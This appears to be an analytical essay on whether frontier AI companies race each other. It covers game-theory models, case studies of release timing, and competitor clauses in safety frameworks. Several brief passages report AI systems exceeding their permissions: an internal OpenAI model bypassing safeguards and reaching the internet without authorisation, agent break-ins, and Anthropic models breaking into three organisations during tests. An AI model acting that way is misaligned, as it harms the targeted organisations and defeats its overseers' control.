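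On these numbers, the racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that outperforms the best scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at 50%. His model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain that much speed, but it can't show that real companies race.

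In Gan's main calculation, each company puts more of its computing power into capability research as more companies join. Each puts in 11% when there are two companies, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four, which is the model's maximum. With four companies, none can speed up in response to a faster rival because all are already at that maximum. The main calculation assumes a fixed total danger, with each company responsible for an equal share. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the companies may slow down as more join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

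He also calculated that if every company had to reserve 25% of its computing power for safety, the companies would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. When he made safety research more productive instead, the companies raced faster, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the improvement. He concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it includes safety audits but no limit on speed. The audits could still reduce the danger.

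*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies that can spend on both safety and performance. In the model, cheaper computing can make developers either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. Giving money to a developer often increases safety if that developer is much more careful than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat more careful. Supporters of a careful company at the frontier would therefore need to show that it is much more careful than its competitors, and the grades in the AI Safety Index are too rough to show that.

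### How strongly a rival reacts

Two invented companies, A and B, can show how the reactions add up. The numbers below are an illustration and don't estimate anything.

Speed of A = A's constant + b × speed of B

Speed of B = B's constant + b × speed of A

The constant is the part of a company's speed that doesn't depend on its rival. It reflects the company's money, staff and ambitions. The number b measures how strongly each company reacts to the other.

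Suppose A finds a new investor and its constant rises by 1. If b is 0.5, B speeds up by 0.5 in response. A then adds another 0.25, B adds 0.125, and so on until the changes become too small to matter. In total, A speeds up by 1/(1 − b²), or about 1.33, and B by b/(1 − b²), or about 0.67.

| b | Change in A's speed | Change in B's speed | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.33 | +0.67 | +2.00 |
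| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| −0.5 | +1.33 | −0.67 | +0.67 |

If b is zero, B doesn't react and A is responsible only for its own speed. If b is −0.5, B slows down by 0.67, and A speeds up further in response. This is better than no reaction if the danger comes from the total amount of hurried work, but worse if it comes from the fastest company alone, because A is now 1.33 faster instead of 1.

When a company holds back, the effects are the same size but in the opposite direction. If A lowers its constant by 1, B slows down when b is 0.5 but speeds up by 0.67 when b is −0.5.

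With more companies, each rival's reaction becomes harder to see. Suppose there are five companies and each reacts to the average speed of the other four, with b at 0.5. If one company's constant rises by 1, its own speed rises by 1.11 and each rival's by only 0.22, but the combined speed of all five still rises by 2.

Economists who study patent races have found reasons why b could be positive or negative. A company close behind may work harder because it can still overtake the leader, while one far behind may give up because it has little chance of winning. Askell and colleagues cite a 2003 model by Doraszelski in which, under some conditions, trailing companies invest more to catch up. They also cite work by Breitmoser and others on races without a finish, which tend to produce one dominant leader. As its advantage grows, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed.

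The frontier developers look more like the close race. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and followers can copy much of what the leaders do. That suggests b is positive among the leading companies and the stronger followers. For a company that can't afford the next generation of data centres, b could easily be zero or negative. If that company can't get more chips but can cut its testing, b could also be close to zero for speed and positive for precautions.

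In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up when one company slows slightly depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies. Each rival's odds of winning improve, so it has less left to gain from hurrying, which is a reason to slow down. But in a crowded field, a head start improves a company's odds more once those odds are closer to even, which is a reason to speed up. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and with five, only if it is worth more than fifteen times as much.

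A large cut has a clearer effect. If one of Gan's three companies almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would achieve. So b is positive, but too small for one company's restraint to solve the problem.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on precautions. Pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased their own risk of a setback at the end.

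Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The main estimate from the fullest statistical models is that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the models included.

The experiment is consistent with a positive b, but it isn't strong evidence about AI companies. The researchers had planned to test whether the size of the risk or a player's general attitude to risk affected behaviour, and found no support for either. They looked at how players reacted to their opponents afterwards. In addition, unsafe players endangered only themselves, whereas a frontier developer's mistake could harm its rivals and the public.

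### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or neither

Whether companies can stop racing depends on what each would do if it trusted the others to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, each company prefers to hold back if the other does too, but may race if it doubts that the other will hold back.

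Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody expects it to pay. They don't claim to know which game AI companies are in. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- The companies gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
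- A company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

In a stag hunt, companies will cooperate if each is confident that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by cheating even when it expects the others to cooperate, so someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a law or a fine. The researchers think repeated contact can also change the payoffs, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later.

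Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses three small games to show that whether racing to build a technology makes sense depends on how dangerous it is. Two players each decide whether to build something. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In the later games, building may also cause a disaster in which each player loses 10 units. The table gives a player's average payoff at three probabilities of disaster.

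| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Neither builds | You build alone | Only your rival builds | Both build | What it pays to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 | Always build |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Copy your rival |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Never build |

With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster passes 45%, then a stag hunt up to 90%. Above 90% it is neither, because no sensible player would build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages don't apply to real companies.

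How much trust a player needs also depends on how likely disaster is. If the chance is 50%, a player does better by holding back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will too. If the chance is 70%, being about 29% sure is enough. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore make cooperation easier even if the companies didn't trust each other any more than before.

But the players may disagree about the danger. Suppose one thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the other thinks it is 60%. The first will build whatever the other does. The second would rather nobody built, but if it knows the first will go ahead, it does better by building too. One optimistic company could therefore start a race among companies that would otherwise have held back.

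Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar three-part result with a more realistic model. In it, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable.

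The firms gain from keeping pace with safety together when the risk of disaster from racing is greater than the profit growth they give up. If both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they kept pace, both would prefer keeping pace when racing carried an effective risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. Firms that expect faster growth would prefer keeping pace only if the risk were larger.

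Even when the firms do hold back, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait. So a follower that speeds up is not necessarily starting a race to the bottom.

These models differ partly in whether a second fast company adds to the danger. In Grace's simple games, one builder creates all the risk and another adds none, so a company has little reason to hold back once its rival has decided to build. In Gan's model, each company adds its own risk, so slowing down helps even when the others continue. Gan's assumption seems better for accidents that can happen separately at each company, while Grace's fits a dangerous capability that everyone will soon be able to copy from its first developer.

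### Whether going fast serves the racer

Grace mainly argues that a company might be wrong to race even if it cares only about itself. Somebody can win a classic arms race, but she wrote in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person starts to sprint because he thinks someone else might sprint first and be less careful.

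She returned to the argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where several cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't mean racing is good for them. A company that cites its rivals' speed to justify its own would also have to show that it benefits from going fast.

Grace presents the best reply as a friend's argument. The friend says that the rival will build powerful AI anyway, and that there is some chance people will survive it. If they do, whoever built it may have enormous influence over the future. The friend thinks their own side is more likely to use the available safety research and less likely to make foolish decisions permanent. The friend accepts that safety work could help the rival too, but says the rival may ignore it. The friend concludes that, with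 so much at stake, even a small chance of winning could make a race worthwhile.

Grace made a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, an AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of winning, but if you put all your effort into safety, you are certain to lose. Half of your safety work also benefits the rival. The rival would spoil a good outcome 5% of the time.

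In Grace's model, the best choice here is to spend everything on safety, even though the danger is fairly small and the rival is worse than you. Most people would probably say you should race. Spending everything on safety gives up any chance of winning, but it gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more. Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good and that changing the numbers can change the answer. She argues only that the case for racing isn't obvious.

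The friend's reply also treats the rival's speed as fixed. If b is positive, the rival speeds up when the company does, so the company gets a smaller lead than it expected and both have less time for safety. The reply works best when b is close to zero and the company really is much more careful than its rival. If every company believes this about itself, some of them are wrong.

Grace's argument is weaker for a company that thinks the danger is small or expects other people to bear most of the harm. In the Time article, she accepts that researchers and investors who want fame and money may care a lot about winning, even if most people don't mind whether Meta beats Microsoft. In Gan's model, for example, each company keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger it adds. Going fast can then be the best choice for each company and still leave all of them worse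 off.

Companies hurry in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt where they don't trust one another, so nobody can tell which game they are in from their speed alone. The difference would show if a leading company slowed down and its rivals could verify that it had. The rivals would slow down too if they were in a stag hunt, but would take the lead if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

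## What the record shows about rivals' reactions

When one company launches a model soon after another, it may only be keeping to a schedule set months earlier. Changed plans, such as a rescheduled launch or a shortened safety review, are better evidence of racing. Google's response to ChatGPT is probably the best-documented example.

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, announced in 2021 but shown to the public only in restricted demonstrations. In mid-December, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff they had to move more cautiously than a start-up, because wrong answers would damage the company's reputation. About a week later, The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. By late January, the newspaper had seen plans for more than 20 new products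 in 2023 and for a "green lane" to speed up ethics reviews of AI projects. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March.

Google seems to have reacted by both releasing sooner and reviewing less. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees who tried Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that a senior manager had overruled her own team's judgement that it wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed the team's concerns to a group of executives, who then approved a limited launch.

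Google would almost certainly have released a chatbot eventually, but ChatGPT very likely led it to do so sooner. Google's leaders were still defending caution two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and a few weeks later they were hurrying to release a chatbot. Nobody outside Google knows how many months earlier the release came as a result.

Other rivals may react less strongly than Google did. Google earned most of its money from search advertising, and Microsoft was about to put OpenAI's technology into its competing search engine, Bing. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 podcast that Google's reaction might have contributed ten times more than anything else to that period's acceleration.

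### The Claude that nobody could use

ChatGPT may itself have been a reaction to a rival. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot quickly, because some feared a competitor would release one before GPT-4 was ready. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. The Atlantic later reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated inside OpenAI.

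Some people go further and claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. One forum commenter called this his best guess but gave it only about a 30% chance. Another replied that Anthropic still deserved credit for holding back, since it was OpenAI that chose to release a product and set off the excitement.

If the press accounts are right, OpenAI's belief that a competitor had something ready was enough to prompt the release of ChatGPT, so keeping a model off the market doesn't necessarily prevent a race. The accounts come from unnamed insiders, though. OpenAI had also already trained the model behind ChatGPT, so the decision affected the release date much more than the technology.

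In 2023 another commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought the whole field forward by 3 to 5 months over about nine months, mainly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. He also guessed that it had led to two product features that would not otherwise have appeared. He offered these numbers as vague guesses, not calculations.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited to launch its chatbot with GPT-4, fear of competitors brought the chatbot forward by roughly that much. The technology itself didn't necessarily advance that much sooner. The person debating the commenter pointed out that OpenAI and its rivals would have continued their research in the meantime, and already had enough money to work at close to full speed. Politicians would also have started paying attention later. The commenter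 thought the effects would compound instead, because an early success attracts money and talent that lead to more successes. They disagreed about whether excitement or capability brings in investment, which can't be settled from the release dates alone.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that the largest version beat its competitors on most common benchmarks. Some people who followed AI safety felt misled, because they had understood that Anthropic would stay close to the frontier without advancing it. A few of them got this impression from conversations with Amodei, who had said in a 2022 podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than others were building.

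Anthropic seems never to have made a formal public commitment not to advance the state of the art. One person who had looked into its strategy before joining the company said he never thought it had ruled this out. Critics answered that Anthropic had benefited from the ambiguity when recruiting staff and seeking supporters. They also cited a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Anthropic could have been consistent if it planned to build the best models and release only the second-best, but investors and safety researchers would probably have formed different ideas of the company.

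People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier at all. Its defenders noted that it was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a newer version of GPT-4 on some. GPT-4's 352-day lead on Epoch AI's index ended around when Claude 3 appeared, which suggests that Anthropic had at least matched GPT-4.

There is little sign that OpenAI hurried in response to Claude 3. It released GPT-4o ten weeks later, on 13 May, but that was the day before Google's annual developer conference, so Google is a more plausible influence on the date. GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025. Soon after Claude 3's release, one commentator estimated in a forum essay that it probably wouldn't bring OpenAI's next model forward, and in the worst case would speed up the field by three months. The release dates are consistent with that guess, but they don't rule out a smaller effect,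 since nobody knows when OpenAI would have released GPT-5 if Claude 3 had been worse.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1, its cheap open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive, welcomed the competition and said "we will pull up some releases", an unusually direct admission that a rival had changed a company's timetable.

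R1 does not explain why OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January or how much outside testing the model received. Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, he thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model's safety and said OpenAI would release it in about two weeks. R1 may still have influenced details such as how much access OpenAI gave free users.

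The large spending plans announced that month also came too early to be reactions to R1. OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project the day after R1's release, but they must have been planning it for months. Microsoft had announced its spending plans before R1 came out.

R1 may have had a clearer effect on OpenAI's attitude to open weights. At the end of January, Altman conceded that the company had been "on the wrong side of history", and in August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019, after postponing them in July to run more safety tests. If OpenAI was reacting to DeepSeek, competition led it to do something riskier but didn't stop it from delaying the release for more testing.

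### Releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it made a similar jump in AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in a few weeks, so the two companies must have been developing these capabilities in parallel. OpenAI may still have changed GPT-5.5's release date or safeguards in response to Mythos.

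Governments influenced some of the later release dates. The US government suspended Fable 5 in June, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A researcher who compared only release dates might mistake a delay ordered by a government for voluntary restraint, or a release made once an order ended for racing.

Such an order could also be a better test of racing than an ordinary launch, because the company doesn't choose when the order comes. If Anthropic's rivals had postponed launches while Fable 5 was unavailable, that would suggest Anthropic had been making them hurry. Testing this would require the rivals' internal schedules from before the order, and those schedules would have to show that the rivals weren't expecting restrictions of their own.

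Four companies released eight models in ten days in November 2026, but this may have been less of a race than it looks. Suppose six developers each release a notable model every six weeks on average, at random times. After any one launch, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the other five will release something within a week, even if nobody is reacting to the launch. The chance that at least four of the six will release something in a particular ten-day period is only 2%, but a year contains about 36 such periods, so this is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once a year.

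### Shared causes and time for testing

Real release dates also have shared causes. Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to most of the leading companies at about the same time, so their larger models tend to arrive together. When investors decide that AI is promising, they fund several developers at once. Ideas also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs. After OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked, for example, other companies built their own because the method was good, and many would have done so even if they hadn't feared OpenAI.

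A good study of release timing would therefore compare each launch with the developer's plan before a rival's announcement. It would also require the dates when the developer received its chips and finished training. Altman's posts about o3-mini provide some of this information, but companies seldom publish so much.

The length of safety testing could show more directly whether competition reduces precautions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some outside testers and its own staff only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, because a company can automate many tests and still leave too little time for problems that take people longer to find. One person who had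 tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

The Washington Post reported a similar case in July 2024. OpenAI employees said the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The chosen date was the day before Google's conference, which suggests that rivalry played some part, but the evidence that the deadline reduced testing is stronger than the evidence that a rival caused the deadline.

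The time between tests is harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the normal interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that the shorter interval had risked rushed and lower-quality work. The change may have improved the tests, but a researcher who only counted evaluations would record it as a loss of caution.

### What companies have written about their competitors

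Safety frameworks contain evidence of how companies expect to react to one another. Several include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. The table quotes four of these clauses.

| Developer | Document | How rivals affect the company's duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
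| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Its use of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | The strictest limits apply to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | It will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

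Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since publishing these editions. Meta's wording can work like a competitor clause, though it isn't explicitly one. If a rival has already released a model that would enable the same catastrophe, Meta can argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable it.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI can use the clause only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic weakened its pledge because of what it expected rivals to do.

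Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required a pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Even then, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the 2026 rewrite, points to such exceptions and argues that people were wrong to see the older policy as unbreakable.

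Anthropic made competition central to its scaling policy when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

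The policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will at least match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
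- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has one careful rival and one careless rival, both a month behind. Anthropic has no significant lead, so the first commitment doesn't apply, and the careless rival prevents the second from applying. The third doesn't require any delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where the commitments don't require it, but outsiders couldn't accuse it of breaking the policy if it didn't pause.

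This gap became more important in November 2026. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated research, which it counts as passed if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI to double the rate of AI progress. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that in its report on Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Anthropic may therefore be close enough to a highly capable model for the first commitment to matter. But the leading models had almost identical scores that month, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had a significant lead.

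The clauses show that companies want to be free to drop a safeguard because of a rival, but they don't prove that any company has done so. A company can also cite competition to justify something it wanted to do anyway. The February rewrite is better evidence, because Anthropic removed a pledge and gave its expectations about rivals as the main reason, though it may also have found the old pledge impractical.

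### How safety practices spread

Good practices can also spread between companies. Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads rivals to copy its safety practices.

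*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way responsible practices can spread between AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and AI companies compete hard for them. But Amodei is defending his own company's strategy and doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

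The frameworks had influences besides Anthropic. METR helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 gave companies until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month, although xAI's was only a draft. The timing suggests that the deadline was a major reason these four published. OpenAI's framework came only three months after Anthropic's and well before Seoul, so OpenAI is more likely than the other four to have copied Anthropic directly.

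Companies can copy exceptions as well as promises. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which included an exception in case rivals acted recklessly, came before the Google and OpenAI clauses in the table. That order is consistent with the view of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who thought Anthropic's later retreat had weakened frameworks at other companies, but it doesn't show that Google or OpenAI borrowed the idea. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several reviewers share its worries.

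Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company that isn't leading can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. thezvi replies that this weakens the case for pushing ahead, since Anthropic could set an example from second or joint first place without encouraging so much racing. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, in which case rivals would gain little by copying them.

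Weighing the two effects requires knowing how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling a few months behind, and how much its rivals would then slow down. The framework case suggests that a developer can have influence without having the best model, because GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude when Anthropic published its policy in 2023.

A later exchange went faster. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models on its own over safety and security concerns. Two weeks later, however, Meta signed the White House accord, which Amodei sees as supporting steps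 similar to embedded evaluators.

The summer's break-ins by AI agents had put OpenAI and Anthropic under the same pressure to accept outside checks, so Altman may not have been copying Anthropic, even though his quick promise makes it look that way. It is also much easier to promise outsiders access to unreleased models than to give it. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The same evidence from OpenAI, with details of what the evaluators could see, would show that the practice itself had spread.

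### The pauses of autumn 2026

In July the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But their support depended on several well-funded companies in different countries stopping at the same time, under identical terms that everyone could verify, and none would commit to going first. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work without such an agreement.

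OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to an incident in which an internal model bypassed safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. OpenAI said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

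On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making its successors more capable.

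Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind and kept working at the same speed, Anthropic would lose nearly half its lead. Chinese developers, which he puts six to twelve months behind, would close between an eighth and a quarter of the gap.

It isn't clear whether either company was responding to the other's restraint. OpenAI had its own incident to deal with in September. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, but both companies must have prepared their announcements beforehand. Amodei's first essay on pacing had already made restraint a public issue in September, and both companies faced questions from regulators and lawmakers about the summer's break-ins.

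The companies have also made sacrifices that would be hard to explain by public relations alone. Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by citing, among other things, the delay to Mythos, support for California's SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. A company can also pause one model while preparing to move much faster later, and thezvi reproduces a critic's list that includes $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

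By early December it was too soon to tell whether Google, xAI or Meta would slow down as well. Their next launches won't show this, because those models were probably in training before Anthropic's announcement. The start dates of their next large training runs would be more useful, but companies rarely disclose them. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Those figures could help rivals check whether OpenAI has slowed down, and would also show them how far they have to go to catch up.

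## Criticising one company when all are competing

Anthropic got the best grade in the AI Safety Index, but people who worry about AI argue about it more than about any other company. Its founders left OpenAI saying they would put safety first, so critics hold it to a higher standard than xAI. Some critics want Anthropic to keep its promises, and others want it to stop building frontier models. Its defenders answer that singling out one company makes little sense when all the leading ones are competing, and they mainly use five arguments.

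### Replaceability

The replaceability argument says that Anthropic makes little difference, because other companies would build the same technology without it:

1. If Anthropic stopped building frontier models, other companies would soon build equally capable ones.
2. People would then face about the same dangers as they do now.
3. An act that makes no difference to anyone isn't wrong.
4. Anthropic therefore does nothing wrong by building its models.

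In a well-known essay on this kind of excuse, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) thought most people would not take it seriously in extreme cases, but found it very hard to refute if acts should be judged mainly by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepted the third premise but thought people are often mistaken in believing their acts make no difference. In one of his examples, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but each bandit leaves with 100 beans, and the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit does one lunch's worth of harm.

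Much of what a frontier developer does adds to the combined effect of the whole industry. Anthropic, for example, buys chips, discovers new methods and competes for customers, as its rivals do. But some of the harms it causes are entirely its own. Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and no rival was about to break into them instead.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, examines the same excuse in the arms trade. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended sales of tear gas to Hong Kong by saying the police could buy it from the United States. Christensen replies that an extra seller can lower the price and so let a government buy more weapons. An extra AI developer can similarly make AI cheaper and more widely used. He also argues that sellers should consult the evidence before they sell. A company that never asked whether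 its model would speed up the field can't excuse itself by finding out later that the model didn't.

The first premise is more plausible now than it was when Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his colleagues there later founded Anthropic with him. The journalist Karen Hao argues in her book about OpenAI that no other company was then ready to spend as much on scaling up language models. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, proposed pooling the company's computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not act on the proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them. In late 2026 several companies have models close to Anthropic's, so if Anthropic had closed, other models would probably be able to do most of what Claude can do within months. But even a few months could matter to someone trying to fix software before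 criminals can attack it.

Derek Parfit rejected the third premise. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, given what the other does, but it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid making everyone responsible for everything, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

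One forum commenter guesses that powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, because most other companies follow their lead. If that is right, and no two of them could have caused the delay without the third, the three are jointly responsible under Parfit's test. Anthropic couldn't excuse itself by pointing to the other two, though it would share the blame with them.

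Parfit later changed his mind, arguing in *What We Together Do* (1988) that we never need to appeal to what a group does, and can ask what each person should do given what they have reason to believe. If holding back alone would do no harm, and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too, each person should hold back. If holding back alone would make things worse, each person first has to predict what the others will do. Anthropic's defenders think it is in this second situation, since they expect less careful companies to set the pace of AI development if it pauses alone.

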